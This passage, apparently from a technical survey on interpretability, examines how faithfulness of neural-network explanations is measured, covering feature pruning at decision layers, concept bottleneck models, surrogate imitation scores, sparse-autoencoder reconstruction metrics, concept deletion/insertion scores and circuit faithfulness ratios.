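In the dense Places-10 layer, accuracy is 83.60% with only the top ten features and 81.20% with only the rest. The other features carry much the same information as the top ten, so as far as accuracy goes, it is fair to say that the top ten are enough for the decision but false to say that the decision depends on them.

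Such redundancy is common in the last layer before the output. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, randomly picked deep features from networks trained on ImageNet and fitted new linear classifiers to them. With a random 20% of a ResNet-50's features, accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 was within 5% of the accuracy with all the features. Different random picks gave similar results, so the useful information was spread across the layer.

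The amount of redundancy depends on the task. Nanda and colleagues could discard 90% of one ResNet-50's features and keep at least 90% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they could discard only 20% on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. They suggest that tasks with more classes may need more features. They also point to neural collapse, the tendency of a trained network's deep features to cluster around one point per training class. Telling ten points apart takes at most nine independent numbers, so 2,048 features are far more than a network trained on ten kinds of scene needs. This may explain the Places-10 result.

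Recent language models show the same pattern. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) examines embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model produces to represent a text. For two of the models, cutting the embedding to eight numbers, 0.2% of its original length, barely affected classification. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) also stores each number less precisely. Three models kept at least 99% of their classification performance with embeddings compressed to less than 0.1% of their original size. Document search suffered more in both cases, so the full embedding holds information that search uses but classification doesn't need.

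These studies measure what a classifier could learn from fewer features, whereas Wong and colleagues measured how an existing layer performs when some of its features are removed. This difference may explain why the results on robust networks appear to conflict. Nanda and colleagues found more redundancy in a robust ResNet-50 than in a standard one, yet the robust ImageNet layer in the table loses more than half its accuracy when it keeps only its top ten features. Many subsets of features may contain enough information for a new classifier, even though the existing weights use all the features.

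Concept bottleneck models, which score named concepts such as "yellow head" and then classify from those scores alone, allow a direct comparison of the two approaches. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that recognises bird species from 370 concepts with 76.46% accuracy. When they kept only the 100 concepts they ranked highest and changed nothing else, accuracy fell to 18.76%. Retraining the model on those 100 concepts raised it to 48.08%. Retraining on 100 randomly chosen concepts gave 24.25%, more than the top-ranked concepts gave without retraining.

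*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) likewise retrains the final classifier from scratch after each removal of concepts and compares the selected concepts with random sets of the same size. This is a good test of whether a selection is useful for the task. But the retrained classifier can use the remaining concepts in ways the original did not, so a good score after retraining is poor evidence about how the original classifier reached its decisions.

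### Accuracy and agreement

Wong and colleagues scored each cut-down layer against the correct labels, but layers with similar accuracy can give different answers. On Places-10, the dense layer classifies 83.30% of images correctly, and using only its top ten features gives 83.60%. Both versions must be right on at least 66.9% of the images, but they could give different answers on all the others. These two accuracies are therefore consistent with anywhere from 0.3% to 33.1% of decisions changing.

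Shi and colleagues give a real example of such a gap. In one version of their ImageNet model, they removed the concepts that their labelling tool had not been asked to look for in each image. Accuracy fell only from 81.44% to 80.86%, but 30.63% of the predictions changed.

Counting changed decisions directly is therefore better. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) did this with four concept bottleneck models that classify bird species. It kept the five concepts with the largest weights for each class, removed the others, and compared each model's new predictions with its previous ones.

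| Model | Final layer before the cut | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | Sparse, an average of five concepts per class | 0.12% |
| LF-CBM | Sparse, with no set number of concepts | 49.21% |
| LaBo | No limit on the number of concepts | 81.40% |
| LM4CV | Dense | 98.34% |

The three high figures are good evidence against explaining those models by their top five concepts. For one photograph, for example, the five largest contributions to LaBo's answer were 0.02 each, while all the other concepts together contributed 41.25.

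VLG-CBM's low figure is much weaker evidence in its favour, because Srivastava and colleagues had already limited its final layer to an average of five concepts per class. For most classes, the cut had little or nothing to remove. The 0.12% is about seven of the 5,790 test images, and it is above zero only because some classes use more than five concepts. Any layer with at most five weights per class would score 0%, however poor its features were. The other models would benefit from the same limit. For one bird, LF-CBM's top five concepts contributed 7.10 and the rest contributed 4.22. When Srivastava and colleagues refitted LF-CBM with an average of five concepts per class, the rest contributed 0.00.

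When a model passes the test by construction, readers can still be sure that a list of five features leaves out almost nothing the final layer used. However, passing doesn't show that the sparse model agrees with the network it replaced, or that its concepts are named accurately. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, trained VLG-CBM with random words in place of its concepts. The model came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network while relying on only one or two "concepts" per prediction. Such a model would easily pass the top-five test even though its explanations would be meaningless.

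Keeping only ten features per class is a more demanding test for the sparse ImageNet layer of Wong and colleagues, which uses about 20 to 30 per class. The test removes more than half of them, but accuracy fell by only 2.5 points. On Places-10, the sparse layer's accuracy is the same with ten features per class as with all of them, and exactly at chance without those ten. This suggests that few classes had more than ten features.

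### Ranking by weight or by contribution

Wong et al. and Srivastava et al. both ranked features by weight, which gives one list per class. But the example explanations in Srivastava et al. list the features with the largest contributions, which differ between images, so the paper's pruning test doesn't directly test those lists.

Ranking by weight can make a model look harder to explain than it is. De Santis and colleagues give the example of pineapples, which appear in ImageNet both peeled and growing in fields. Covering all the photographs in the class may take many concepts, although each photograph involves only a few. Keeping only the five largest weights could remove the concepts that decided a particular image, even if five contributions would have explained it well.

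Cutting each class separately can also keep a feature for one class and remove it for another. In the fox network from the first section, the two largest fox weights belong to the ears and the tail tip, and the two largest wolf weights belong to the long legs and the fur texture. If each class keeps only its own two features and its bias, the logits are 2.8 for fox and 3.2 for wolf, and the prediction changes from fox to wolf. The fur texture, which cancels out in the full layer, now counts only for wolf.

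If both classes instead keep the fur texture and the coat, the two features that contribute most to the fox logit, the fox logit is higher, at 4.5 to 1.7. But this version favours the explanation, because it selects evidence for the predicted class and may discard the best evidence for its rivals. One way to allow for this is to compare the top features with a random choice of other features that support the prediction.

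Shi and colleagues made this comparison with their multimodal model, which scores both the image and the name of each class on the same concepts. It multiplies the two scores for each concept and adds up only the largest products. For every image in the ImageNet validation set, they ranked the concepts by contribution and kept or removed the top few. The random concepts used for comparison also had positive contributions. With nothing removed, accuracy was 81.74%.

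| Number of concepts | Keep top | Remove top | Keep random | Remove random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.44 | 59.91 | 18.34 | 74.51 |
| 2 | 70.73 | 31.62 | 36.15 | 62.48 |
| 3 | 79.16 | 12.87 | 54.91 | 47.80 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 3.86 | 76.42 | 22.08 |

The result for keeping five concepts again follows partly from the model's design. If the model adds up five products, keeping the five largest for the predicted class leaves that class's total unchanged before the final rescaling. No product is negative, so removing the other concepts can lower the other classes' totals but not raise them. Five random concepts do nearly as well because only about ten concepts are typically involved for each image, so a random five will include several of the top ones. The gap is even smaller on the bird data, with 76.46% for the top five and 75.04% for a random five.

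The smaller sets are more informative. Keeping only the top three concepts preserves almost all of the ImageNet accuracy, while keeping three random ones loses a third of it. Removing the top three also lowers accuracy far more than removing a random three. For this model, the top-ranked concepts are nearly sufficient and largely necessary, at least as measured by accuracy.

Tests that keep or remove the top features are still needed when every contribution is known exactly. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) learn a new version of the matching score used by CLIP, a network that matches images to text. The new score is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, and they call the resulting explanations "faithful to the model's decision process by construction". That is true of the complete sum in the new version,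 which covers 4,751 concepts for the full ImageNet. But an exact sum doesn't guarantee that its few largest contributions are sufficient or necessary for a decision.

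## Scoring an explanation that approximates the original network

Wong and colleagues replaced a network's last layer and explained the replacement. Another option is to leave the network unchanged and train a small surrogate to imitate its output. The surrogate's few features then serve as the explanation. This explanation is only as good as the imitation, and different ways of scoring the imitation can disagree sharply.

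### Two scores for an imitated logit

Qi and colleagues explain one class at a time. For each class, they train a surrogate that takes activations from inside the network and returns an approximation of that class's logit. They then compute two scores:

- F_reg = the average of |approximate logit − original logit| over the test images (low is good)
- F_cls = the share of test images on which the network's decision stays the same when the approximate logit replaces the original (high is good)

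For F_cls, all the other classes keep their original logits, so the score depends only on whether the approximated logit exceeds the highest of them. In the fox example, the fox logit is 8.6 and the wolf logit is 1.0. Approximating the fox logit as 8.5 gives an error of 0.1 and approximating it as 2.0 gives an error of 6.6, but the predicted class is fox in both cases.

### How SRAE builds its features

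The sparse reconstruction autoencoder (SRAE) of Qi and colleagues is meant to stop the surrogate from simply using the logit itself as its only feature. SRAE is a small neural network with layers of 800, 100 and 5 units, and its input is the 4,096 activations of an image network's first fully connected layer. Qi and colleagues call the five final units x-features. The approximate logit is a weighted sum of them, so each x-feature has a contribution, as in a decision layer. Leaving aside the usual penalties on large weights, training minimises

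squared logit error + β × (average of log(1 + q × Q_k) over all activations k) + η × overlap

The middle term penalizes errors in reconstructing the 4,096 activations from the five x-features. Q_k is SRAE's average squared error on activation k. Because of the logarithm, the penalty grows more slowly as the error gets larger. With q = 1, an increase in Q_k from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to that activation's penalty, but an increase from 10 to 11 adds only 0.09. SRAE can therefore learn to reconstruct some activations well and leave large errors on the rest, ideally those irrelevant to the class. A copy of the logit would reconstruct few activations, so the x-features have to contain more information than the logit alone. The overlap term is the average squared cosine similarity between pairs of x-features, and it discourages duplicates.

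The word "sparse" in the name refers to the activations that SRAE rebuilds. Each x-feature can still depend on all 4,096 inputs.

Qi and colleagues also score the heat maps that show where in an image the evidence for each x-feature lies. Locality measures how widely a heat map spreads over the parts of a bird. The data set marks 15 parts with one point each, so they assign each pixel inside the bird's bounding box to the nearest point and count everything outside the box as a sixteenth part. If p is the share of the heat map on a given part, locality is the entropy −Σ p × log p. Lower scores are better, and the score is 0 when the whole map falls on one part.

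Orthogonality measures how much the heat maps of different x-features coincide. Its main version squares every entry in the table of correlations between the maps, sums the squares, takes the square root and subtracts √n, where n is the number of x-features. Five uncorrelated maps score 0 and five identical maps score 2.76.

### Results on birds and scenes

Qi and colleagues trained a separate surrogate for each of 200 bird species and each of ten kinds of room. They compared SRAE with a plain neural network trained only to match the logit, with two ordinary autoencoders, and with the lasso, which selects existing activations and adds them up. They computed F_reg on the training images and F_cls on the test images.

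| Surrogate | F_reg, birds | F_cls, birds | Orthogonality, birds | Locality, birds | F_cls, scenes | Locality, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAE | 0.08 | 99.99% | 0.66 | 1.97 | 94.79% | 2.72 |
| Plain neural network | 0.07 | 100.0% | 0.98 | 2.44 | 94.86% | 2.78 |
| Autoencoder that also matches the logit | 0.10 | 99.98% | 0.88 | 2.20 | 93.29% | 2.78 |
| Lasso | 3.58 | 71.53% | 1.21 | 2.11 | 88.55% | 2.73 |
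| Autoencoder that ignores the logit | 4.15 | 69.28% | 0.63 | 2.12 | 88.42% | 2.76 |

On birds, SRAE's F_reg rises to 0.17 on the test images, which is still small for logits that usually lie between 0 and 50. The plain network imitates the logit slightly better than SRAE, so any reason to prefer SRAE must come from the other two scores. With natural logarithms, SRAE's locality on birds corresponds to an even spread over about seven parts, compared with about eleven for the plain network. The typical correlation between two heat maps is about 0.4 for SRAE and 0.5 for the plain network. On scenes, the differences in locality are negligible. Qi and colleagues point out that an x-feature for a bed can also fall on objects labelled "blanket", "pillow" or "comforter", which raises its entropy.

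They also checked whether the highlighted regions were enough for the network to classify the images. They blacked out the pixels that the heat maps ranked lowest, filled the gaps with an automatic image-repair method, and ran the network on the result. Accuracy on 30 bird species fell from 88.0% to 84.3% with five heat maps and to 67.4% with a single heat map for the whole logit, although five maps may also leave more of the image visible than one.

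An x-feature can approximate a logit well without having a single meaning. For the downy woodpecker, one x-feature highlighted the red spot on the male's head but highlighted stripes on females, which have no red spot.

### How the choice of test images affects the scores

Each bird surrogate was tested on 8 to 10 images of its own species and 2,000 of other species. On an image of another species, the explained class's logit is normally far below the highest one, so replacing it with almost any low value leaves the decision unchanged. A surrogate that ignored the image and always returned a very low number would change the decision only on the nine or so images of its own species, giving it an F_cls of about 99.5%. For scenes, with about 1,000 images of the right room and 4,000 of others, the F_cls of such a surrogate would be roughly 80%.

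The 99.99% for birds is therefore less impressive than it looks. The lasso's 71.53% is odd because it is far below what this useless surrogate would score. If every test image counts equally, as the definition implies, the lasso must have changed more than a quarter of the decisions on other species. One possible cause is that Qi and colleagues gave each species' own images extra weight in training, which could push the approximate logit too high on images of other species. The lasso imitates the network badly, but the figure doesn't mean it preserved 72% of the decisions in favour of the species it was explaining.

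F_reg is needed alongside F_cls because it would expose the surrogate that always returns the same number, since the original logit varies from image to image even when the network has no chance of predicting the class. But F_reg averages over the same uneven mix of images, so it can stay low despite large errors on the right species. For example, an error of 10 on nine images of the right species and 0.12 on 2,000 others gives an F_reg of 0.16, about the same as SRAE's test score. It would be safer to report both scores separately for images that the network assigns to the explained class, since readers usually want those decisions explained.

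### Predicting labels and copying a logit

Qi and colleagues conclude that it is almost impossible to imitate the network by selecting a few existing features. On 30 bird species, the lasso's average error on test images fell from 3.70 with 8 features to 2.99 with 21, 1.84 with 68 and 1.03 with 232. But Wong and colleagues lost less than two points of ImageNet accuracy with 20 to 30 features per class.

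Wong and colleagues fitted their sparse model to the correct labels, so it only has to give the right class the highest score. The lasso of Qi and colleagues has to reproduce a particular number for every image, including images on which the class scores far below the top class.

In the fox network, the fur texture adds 0.8 times its value to both logits, so a model that predicts labels can drop it without changing its predictions. But if its value ranges from 0 to 5 across photographs, it moves the fox logit by up to 4, and a copy of that logit has to include it. A layer fitted to labels can also choose new weights that concentrate the evidence in a few features, while a copy has to follow the old weights even if they spread the evidence over many. A few features can therefore be enough for a new model that predicts labels well, even when copying the logit, which would explain the old model,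 takes more.

The choice of layer probably also contributed to the lasso's failure. Wong and colleagues used the last layer before the output, where each logit is exactly a weighted sum of the features. Qi and colleagues used an earlier layer, with nonlinear steps between it and the logit, so a weighted sum might not match the logit even if it included every feature. On scenes, the lasso still had an error of 1.31 with 1,782 features. SRAE is nonlinear, so it doesn't have this limitation. A cleaner comparison would fit two sparse models to the same last-layer features, one to predict the labels and the other to predict the original logits.

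A surrogate can also imitate a network closely yet predict the actual outcomes less well than a similar model fitted directly to them. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variance in those predictions but only 67% of the variance in the actual costs. A linear model fitted directly to the costs accounted for 78%, and the network itself for 87%. With enough data, a network that had learned the true average cost for every kind of patient would have the same best linear fit as the actual costs. The gap between the two linear models therefore suggests that the surrogate copied some of the network's mistakes, as a faithful imitation should.

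Another of Eshbaugh's experiments trained a network to predict Californian house prices, using only districts in the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate imitated the network about equally well in those districts and in the richest tenth, accounting for roughly 65% of the variance in the network's predictions in both groups. But it predicted actual prices less accurately than the network in the middle group and more accurately in the richest. A surrogate's accuracy in predicting true values is therefore a poor guide to how well it explains a network.

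### The completeness score

Some explanations consist of directions in a layer, called concepts, with no rule for computing an output from them. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) measures whether a set of concepts contains enough information to recover the network's performance. The method scores an input on each concept by how closely its activations align with that direction. A second model, the decoder, estimates the whole layer from the concept scores alone, and the rest of the original network classifies the input from that estimate.

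completeness = (best accuracy from the concept scores − accuracy of random guessing) / (accuracy of the original network − accuracy of random guessing)

If the network is right 90% of the time, random guessing 10% and the rebuilt version 74%, completeness is 64/80, or 0.8.

The completeness score applies to the whole set of concepts. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that checks whether an odd number of independent yes-or-no concepts is present, each present half the time. All the concepts together have a completeness of 1. If one is missing, the rest predict the model's output no better than chance and their completeness is 0, even though the model uses every one of them.

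The formula compares answers with the correct labels, so it has the same weakness as the accuracy tests in the previous section. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, replace the correct labels with the model's own answers. They prove that, for a single yes-or-no concept and a model with two possible answers, the first accuracy in the formula is the accuracy of guessing the model's more common answer for inputs with the concept and its more common answer for inputs without it. Suppose 30% of photographs show stripes, and the model answers "zebra" for 80% of those and 10% of the rest. The best guesses are "zebra" for photographs with stripes and "not zebra" for the rest, which match the model's answers 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 87% of the time.

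Feng and colleagues conclude that completeness measures sufficiency, not necessity. It is also a weaker sufficiency than the kind tested by ablation. If the model relied on grassland rather than stripes, and grassland appeared in exactly the same photographs as stripes, "stripes" would still score 87%.

Another problem is that a flexible decoder can use information that a reader would never get from the concept's name. If the "stripes" score were 0.71 for zebras and 0.74 for tigers, the decoder could use that difference to tell the animals apart, while the reader would see only that both have stripes. Yeh and colleagues used a decoder with 500 hidden units, and *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, a later review by Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), recommends a flexible class of models such as deep networks.

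Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested the decoder on a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 kinds of object. They began with a perfect explanation, in which each class has one concept pointing along its decision weights. The decoder's predictions matched the network's on 9.02% of images. When they replaced these concepts with random directions, agreement rose to 97.6%, although the logits were off by an average of 168. With a different training objective, agreement was about 6% for both the perfect and the random concepts.

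The perfect explanation contains each logit almost exactly, so some decoder should be able to recover the answers, and the 9% most likely reflects a failure of training. The score is defined in terms of the best possible decoder, but the published value can only reflect the decoder that training found.

Kumar and Ahuja propose Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), a measure that needs no training. It multiplies each concept score by the importance that the explanation assigns to it and sums the results to get a logit. It then compares the explanation's outputs with the original network's across all classes, using the average absolute error in the logits and half the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 1. The perfect explanation necessarily gets an error of 0 because SURF has the same form as a linear decision layer.

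A more informative test kept the perfect directions but made the importances random. SURF's decisions still matched the network's on 97.5% of images, but the probability error was 0.862. Agreement between decisions can hide large errors in the rest of the output, just as F_cls can.

They then scored seven explanation methods with five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder had the lowest probability error, 0.195, and agreed with the network on 99.2% of images. ICE agreed on 98.9%, but its probability error was 0.628. On VGG11, an older network, the sparse autoencoder's agreement fell to 62.4% and its probability error rose to 0.567. SURF applies only to the last layer because it relies on contributions adding up to a logit.

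### Recovered loss

Researchers usually score sparse autoencoders inside a language model by loss recovered, which compares the loss added by the reconstruction with the loss added by setting the layer to zero. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) treats loss recovered as a measure of faithfulness to the original model.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) show in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that a high score can hide a large drop in performance. They worked with the residual stream, the running total that carries information from one layer of a language model to the next. Setting it to zero ruins the model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Their SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of the loss, but they estimated that GPT-4 running on the reconstructions had the same loss as a language model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computing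 power.

The loss also depends only on the probability the model gives to the word that came next, so a reconstruction could change all the other probabilities without changing the loss. Gao and colleagues therefore also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the full sets of probabilities before and after the replacement.

Recovered loss is also a poor indicator of whether the SAE has found the right features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one design recovered 0.995 of the loss with a training budget of 5 million and 0.997 with a budget of 500 million. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, compares SAEs trained from different random starting points. When computing power was limited, reconstruction could appear to stop improving while the similarity between the dictionaries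 was still within 1.5% of a baseline for random dictionaries. Two researchers could then reconstruct the same decision equally accurately but explain it with different features.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that this can happen even with perfect reconstruction. Suppose a layer's activations always lie along one direction, and for one input they are (1, 0). One latent pointing in that direction would describe them exactly, but so would two latents with directions (0.1, 0.995) and (0.1, −0.995), each with an activation of 5, because their second coordinates cancel. Infinitely many such pairs exist, and some have almost nothing in common with others. Removing both latents in this pair leaves a squared error of 1, while removing only one leaves 25, so an ablation test would make each latent look far more important than the two together.

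*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data, where the true features are known. Each activation consisted of 100 numbers built from 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features (BatchTopK, for example, found 3). The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. An explanation built on such a dictionary would tend to leave out rare features, even if they determined the output being explained.

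### What the reconstruction error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that much of the reconstruction error is systematic, so leaving it out of an explanation matters more than if it were random noise. A linear formula fitted to predict the error from the original activations accounted for 15% to 72% of its variance, depending on the SAE, which suggests that the dictionary misses whole groups of directions. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages of text as smaller ones. In the middle layers they studied, increasing the dictionary size while keeping the number of active latents fixed left the unpredicted part of the error about the same size. The predicted and unpredicted parts both increased the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

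It is less clear whether SAE errors are unusually harmful. According to Engels and colleagues, Gurnee found that replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction increased the loss more than random changes of the same size did. Two later studies found no such difference when the random changes pointed from one real activation towards another. This comparison is probably fairer, because a model may be insensitive to directions that its activations never take.

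The size of the error doesn't show which decisions it affects. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* constructs two reconstructions of a pair of units, A and B, with the same squared error and the same number of active latents. The first reconstruction distorts A more, and the second distorts B more. A decision that depends only on A is therefore better preserved in the second, but no overall error score would show this difference.

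*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in practice. It scores how well classifiers recognise anatomy from SAE latents, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best SAEs for two trained image networks kept 90% and 93% of the original score of about 0.91. SAEs for a network with random weights scored only 0.61 to 0.65, though they often reconstructed its activations about as accurately, explaining 59% to 92% of the variance, so a good reconstruction does not show that a layer contains anything useful.

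Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, try to give a guarantee instead of a score. They run the language model on SAE reconstructions, using only latents that were active on a separate sample of text, and prove that

loss of the original model ≤ loss of this stand-in + average loss gap + Δ × share of texts that need other latents

Here Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. The loss gap is the absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model running on full reconstructions, averaged over texts. Because it uses absolute differences, an improvement on one text can't cancel out damage on another, as it can in recovered loss. The published bound adds a margin for the limited number of test texts.

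The guarantee counts as informative if the bound is lower than the loss from guessing every word with equal probability. The bounds for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B met this standard, but it is a weak test because these models predict text far better than chance. The comparison between layers is more useful. In Llama-3-8B, later layers gave much tighter bounds, partly because the SAEs reconstructed their activations better and the rest of the model amplified the errors less. In GPT-2 Small, the choice of layer made little difference.

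## Removing features inside the network

At the decision layer, removing a feature subtracts a known amount from each logit. Earlier in the network, the remaining layers still process the altered activations, so the effect of a removal depends on what else is present. Suppose a later unit adds two features, subtracts 3, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. When both features are 2, the output is 1. Setting either or both to zero reduces the output to 0, so each feature appears to account for the entire output. If the unit instead output the larger of the two values, the output would stay at 2 when either feature was removed and fall to 0 only when both were.

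To measure the effects of removing features, researchers have to rerun the rest of the network after each removal, because they can't read these effects off a single set of weights. The results depend on which features they remove together, in what order, and what they replace them with.

### Deleting and inserting concepts

FACE, the method of Bhusal and colleagues, explains image classifiers by concepts, which are directions in a layer, learned separately for each class. It cuts correctly classified images of the class into patches, records the activations A for each patch, and uses non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate A as U × Wᵀ, where U and W are tables of non-negative numbers. Each column of W is the direction of one concept, and U contains the strength of each concept in each patch. FACE adds a penalty, with strength λ, on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's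 predictions from A and those from the approximation. Bhusal and colleagues use 25 concepts per class and rank them by how much of the variation in the output each accounts for when all the concepts vary.

They then compute a concept deletion score (C-Del) as follows:

1. Rebuild the activations from all r concepts and measure the network's accuracy, Acc₀.
2. Set the most important concept to zero everywhere, rebuild the activations, and measure the accuracy again, Acc₁.
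3. Remove the second most important concept as well, and continue until none are left.
4. Add up the losses in accuracy, Acc₀ − Acc₁, Acc₀ − Acc₂ and so on, and divide the total by r + 1.

Concept insertion (C-Ins) sets every concept to zero, then restores them one at a time, most important first. The score is the area under the accuracy curve divided by r, with straight lines joining the points. Higher scores are better on both tests. Suppose there are four concepts, and accuracy during deletion goes from 100% to 40%, 10%, 0% and 0%. The losses at the five points add up to 3.5, so C-Del is 3.5/5 = 0.70. If accuracy during insertion goes from 0% to 70%, 95%, 100% and 100%, C-Ins is 0.79.

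In these experiments, only an averaging step and the linear decision layer come after the concepts, so each concept still adds a fixed amount to each logit. The same procedure works at earlier layers, where concepts no longer add fixed amounts.

On ten ImageNet classes, FACE scored 0.891 for deletion with a ResNet-34. CRAFT and ICE, two earlier factorisation methods that ignore the network's predictions, scored 0.752 and 0.484. The insertion scores were much closer, at 0.969, 0.932 and 0.908. It is unclear how much of FACE's advantage comes from its penalty. Bhusal and colleagues used λ = 10⁻⁵ in some of their main ImageNet tests, but in a separate comparison of settings, the average divergence was 0.302 both at that value and at 10⁻²⁵, where the penalty is practically absent. The starting point of the fit clearly mattered, since C-Del for the "golf" class was 0.92 when the fit started from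 a structured approximation of the activations and 0.39 when it started from random numbers.

Scores on different data sets are also hard to compare. On a face data set with four classes, FACE's deletion score was only 0.635, which Bhusal and colleagues attribute to the small number of classes. Part of the reason may be that, with every concept at zero, the decision layer has only its biases and predicts the same class for every image. About a quarter of the images would then still count as correct, making a score much above 0.72 unlikely.

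### When insertion scores saturate

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) proposes Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which names concepts before fitting them. A language model generates 25 phrases for each class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat, and CLIP scores how well each phrase matches each part of the image. LAD uses these scores as a fixed U and learns only the directions W. For a new image, it keeps the directions and estimates the strengths from the network's own activations.

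The table compares LAD with the other methods on ImageNet, a data set of scenes, and retinal photographs that each show one of four groups of eye disease.

| Method | ImageNet, C-Ins | ImageNet, C-Del | Scenes, C-Ins | Scenes, C-Del | Retina, C-Ins | Retina, C-Del |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 | 0.980 | 0.954 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 | 0.980 | 0.863 |
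| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.980 | 0.850 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 | 0.980 | 0.455 |

On the retinal images, all four methods have an insertion score of 0.98. These scores have probably reached their ceiling, because with 25 concepts the formula gives 0.98 when accuracy rises from zero to 100% as soon as the first concept is inserted. One concept can be enough because each method learns its concepts from images of a single class, so almost any of them may point towards that class, and the class only has to score higher than the others by any margin.

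A saturated score can't rank the methods. It also can't show whether the top-ranked concept was a better choice than the tenth, or how much of the network's confidence it restored. Inserting the concepts in random order would help test the ranking, and measuring probability instead of accuracy would help show the change in confidence.

The ceiling also depends on the number of concepts, r. If accuracy starts at 100% and falls to zero, the ceiling is 1 − 1/(2r) for insertion and r/(r + 1) for deletion. When Akash and colleagues increased the number of concepts from 10 to 100 on ImageNet, C-Ins rose from 0.941 to 0.992. The rise in the ceiling from 0.95 to 0.995 accounts for most of this gain, though they treat the gain as an improvement in faithfulness.

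The deletion scores on the retinal images do differ between the methods. By the same formula, ICE's score of 0.455 means that accuracy averaged about 50% over the 25 deletions, so the remaining concepts often preserved the decision. LAD's score of 0.954 means that removing a single concept left accuracy at no more than about 20%, so one concept was nearly enough for the decision and the other 24 could seldom replace it.

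These results depend on how each method divides up the activations as well as on the network, which was the same for all four methods. If a method splits one useful direction into two near-copies, deleting the first leaves the second in place, so C-Del falls even though the network has not changed. This effect can be large. When Akash and colleagues let the method learn U on ImageNet instead of fixing it with CLIP, C-Del fell from 0.902 to 0.507, while accuracy with all the concepts stayed at 100%. A low deletion score can therefore occur because a method has spread one piece of evidence over several concepts, even if the network uses them.

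### Faithfulness and completeness of circuits

For language models, researchers usually test a set of units spread over many layers. A set that carries out a particular behaviour is called a circuit. The models are transformers, in which attention heads that move information between words alternate with MLP blocks that process the information at each word separately.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for the circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Let m be the model's average preference for the right verb, measured as a difference between log probabilities. To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average value and run the model:

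- faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))
- completeness = (m(rest) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m(nothing) is the result with every unit set to its average, and m(rest) is the result with only the circuit's units set to their averages. The ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The term "completeness" is confusing because a low value is good here, whereas Yeh and colleagues use it for a score that should be high.

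Suppose m is 4.5 for the whole model and 0.5 with everything at its average, so the units together add 4.0. If the circuit adds 3.2 and the rest adds 0.8, faithfulness is 0.8 and completeness is 0.2. But some units may work against the right answer. If the circuit adds 4.8 and the rest subtracts 0.8, the results are:

| Units left working | m | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5 | 1 |
| None | 0.5 | 0 |
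| Circuit only | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| Rest only | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Faithfulness exceeds 1 because the test has removed units that were lowering the model's performance. A score of 1.2 is no better than 0.8, since both circuits leave out units that changed the result by 0.2.

The two ratios add up to 1 here because the contributions are additive, as they are at the decision layer. Deeper in the network, the contributions may not be additive. If the behaviour depends on the unit from the start of this section that needs both its features, and the circuit includes only one of them, neither the circuit nor the rest of the network can produce the behaviour alone. With zero as the neutral value, both ratios are then 0, which is a perfect score for completeness even though the circuit reproduces none of the behaviour and so fails on faithfulness.

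Averages can also hide errors. Suppose the whole model scores 4.5 on each of two sentences, and the circuit scores 8 on one and 1 on the other. The circuit's average is also 4.5, so its faithfulness is 1 even though its scores are far from the model's on both sentences.

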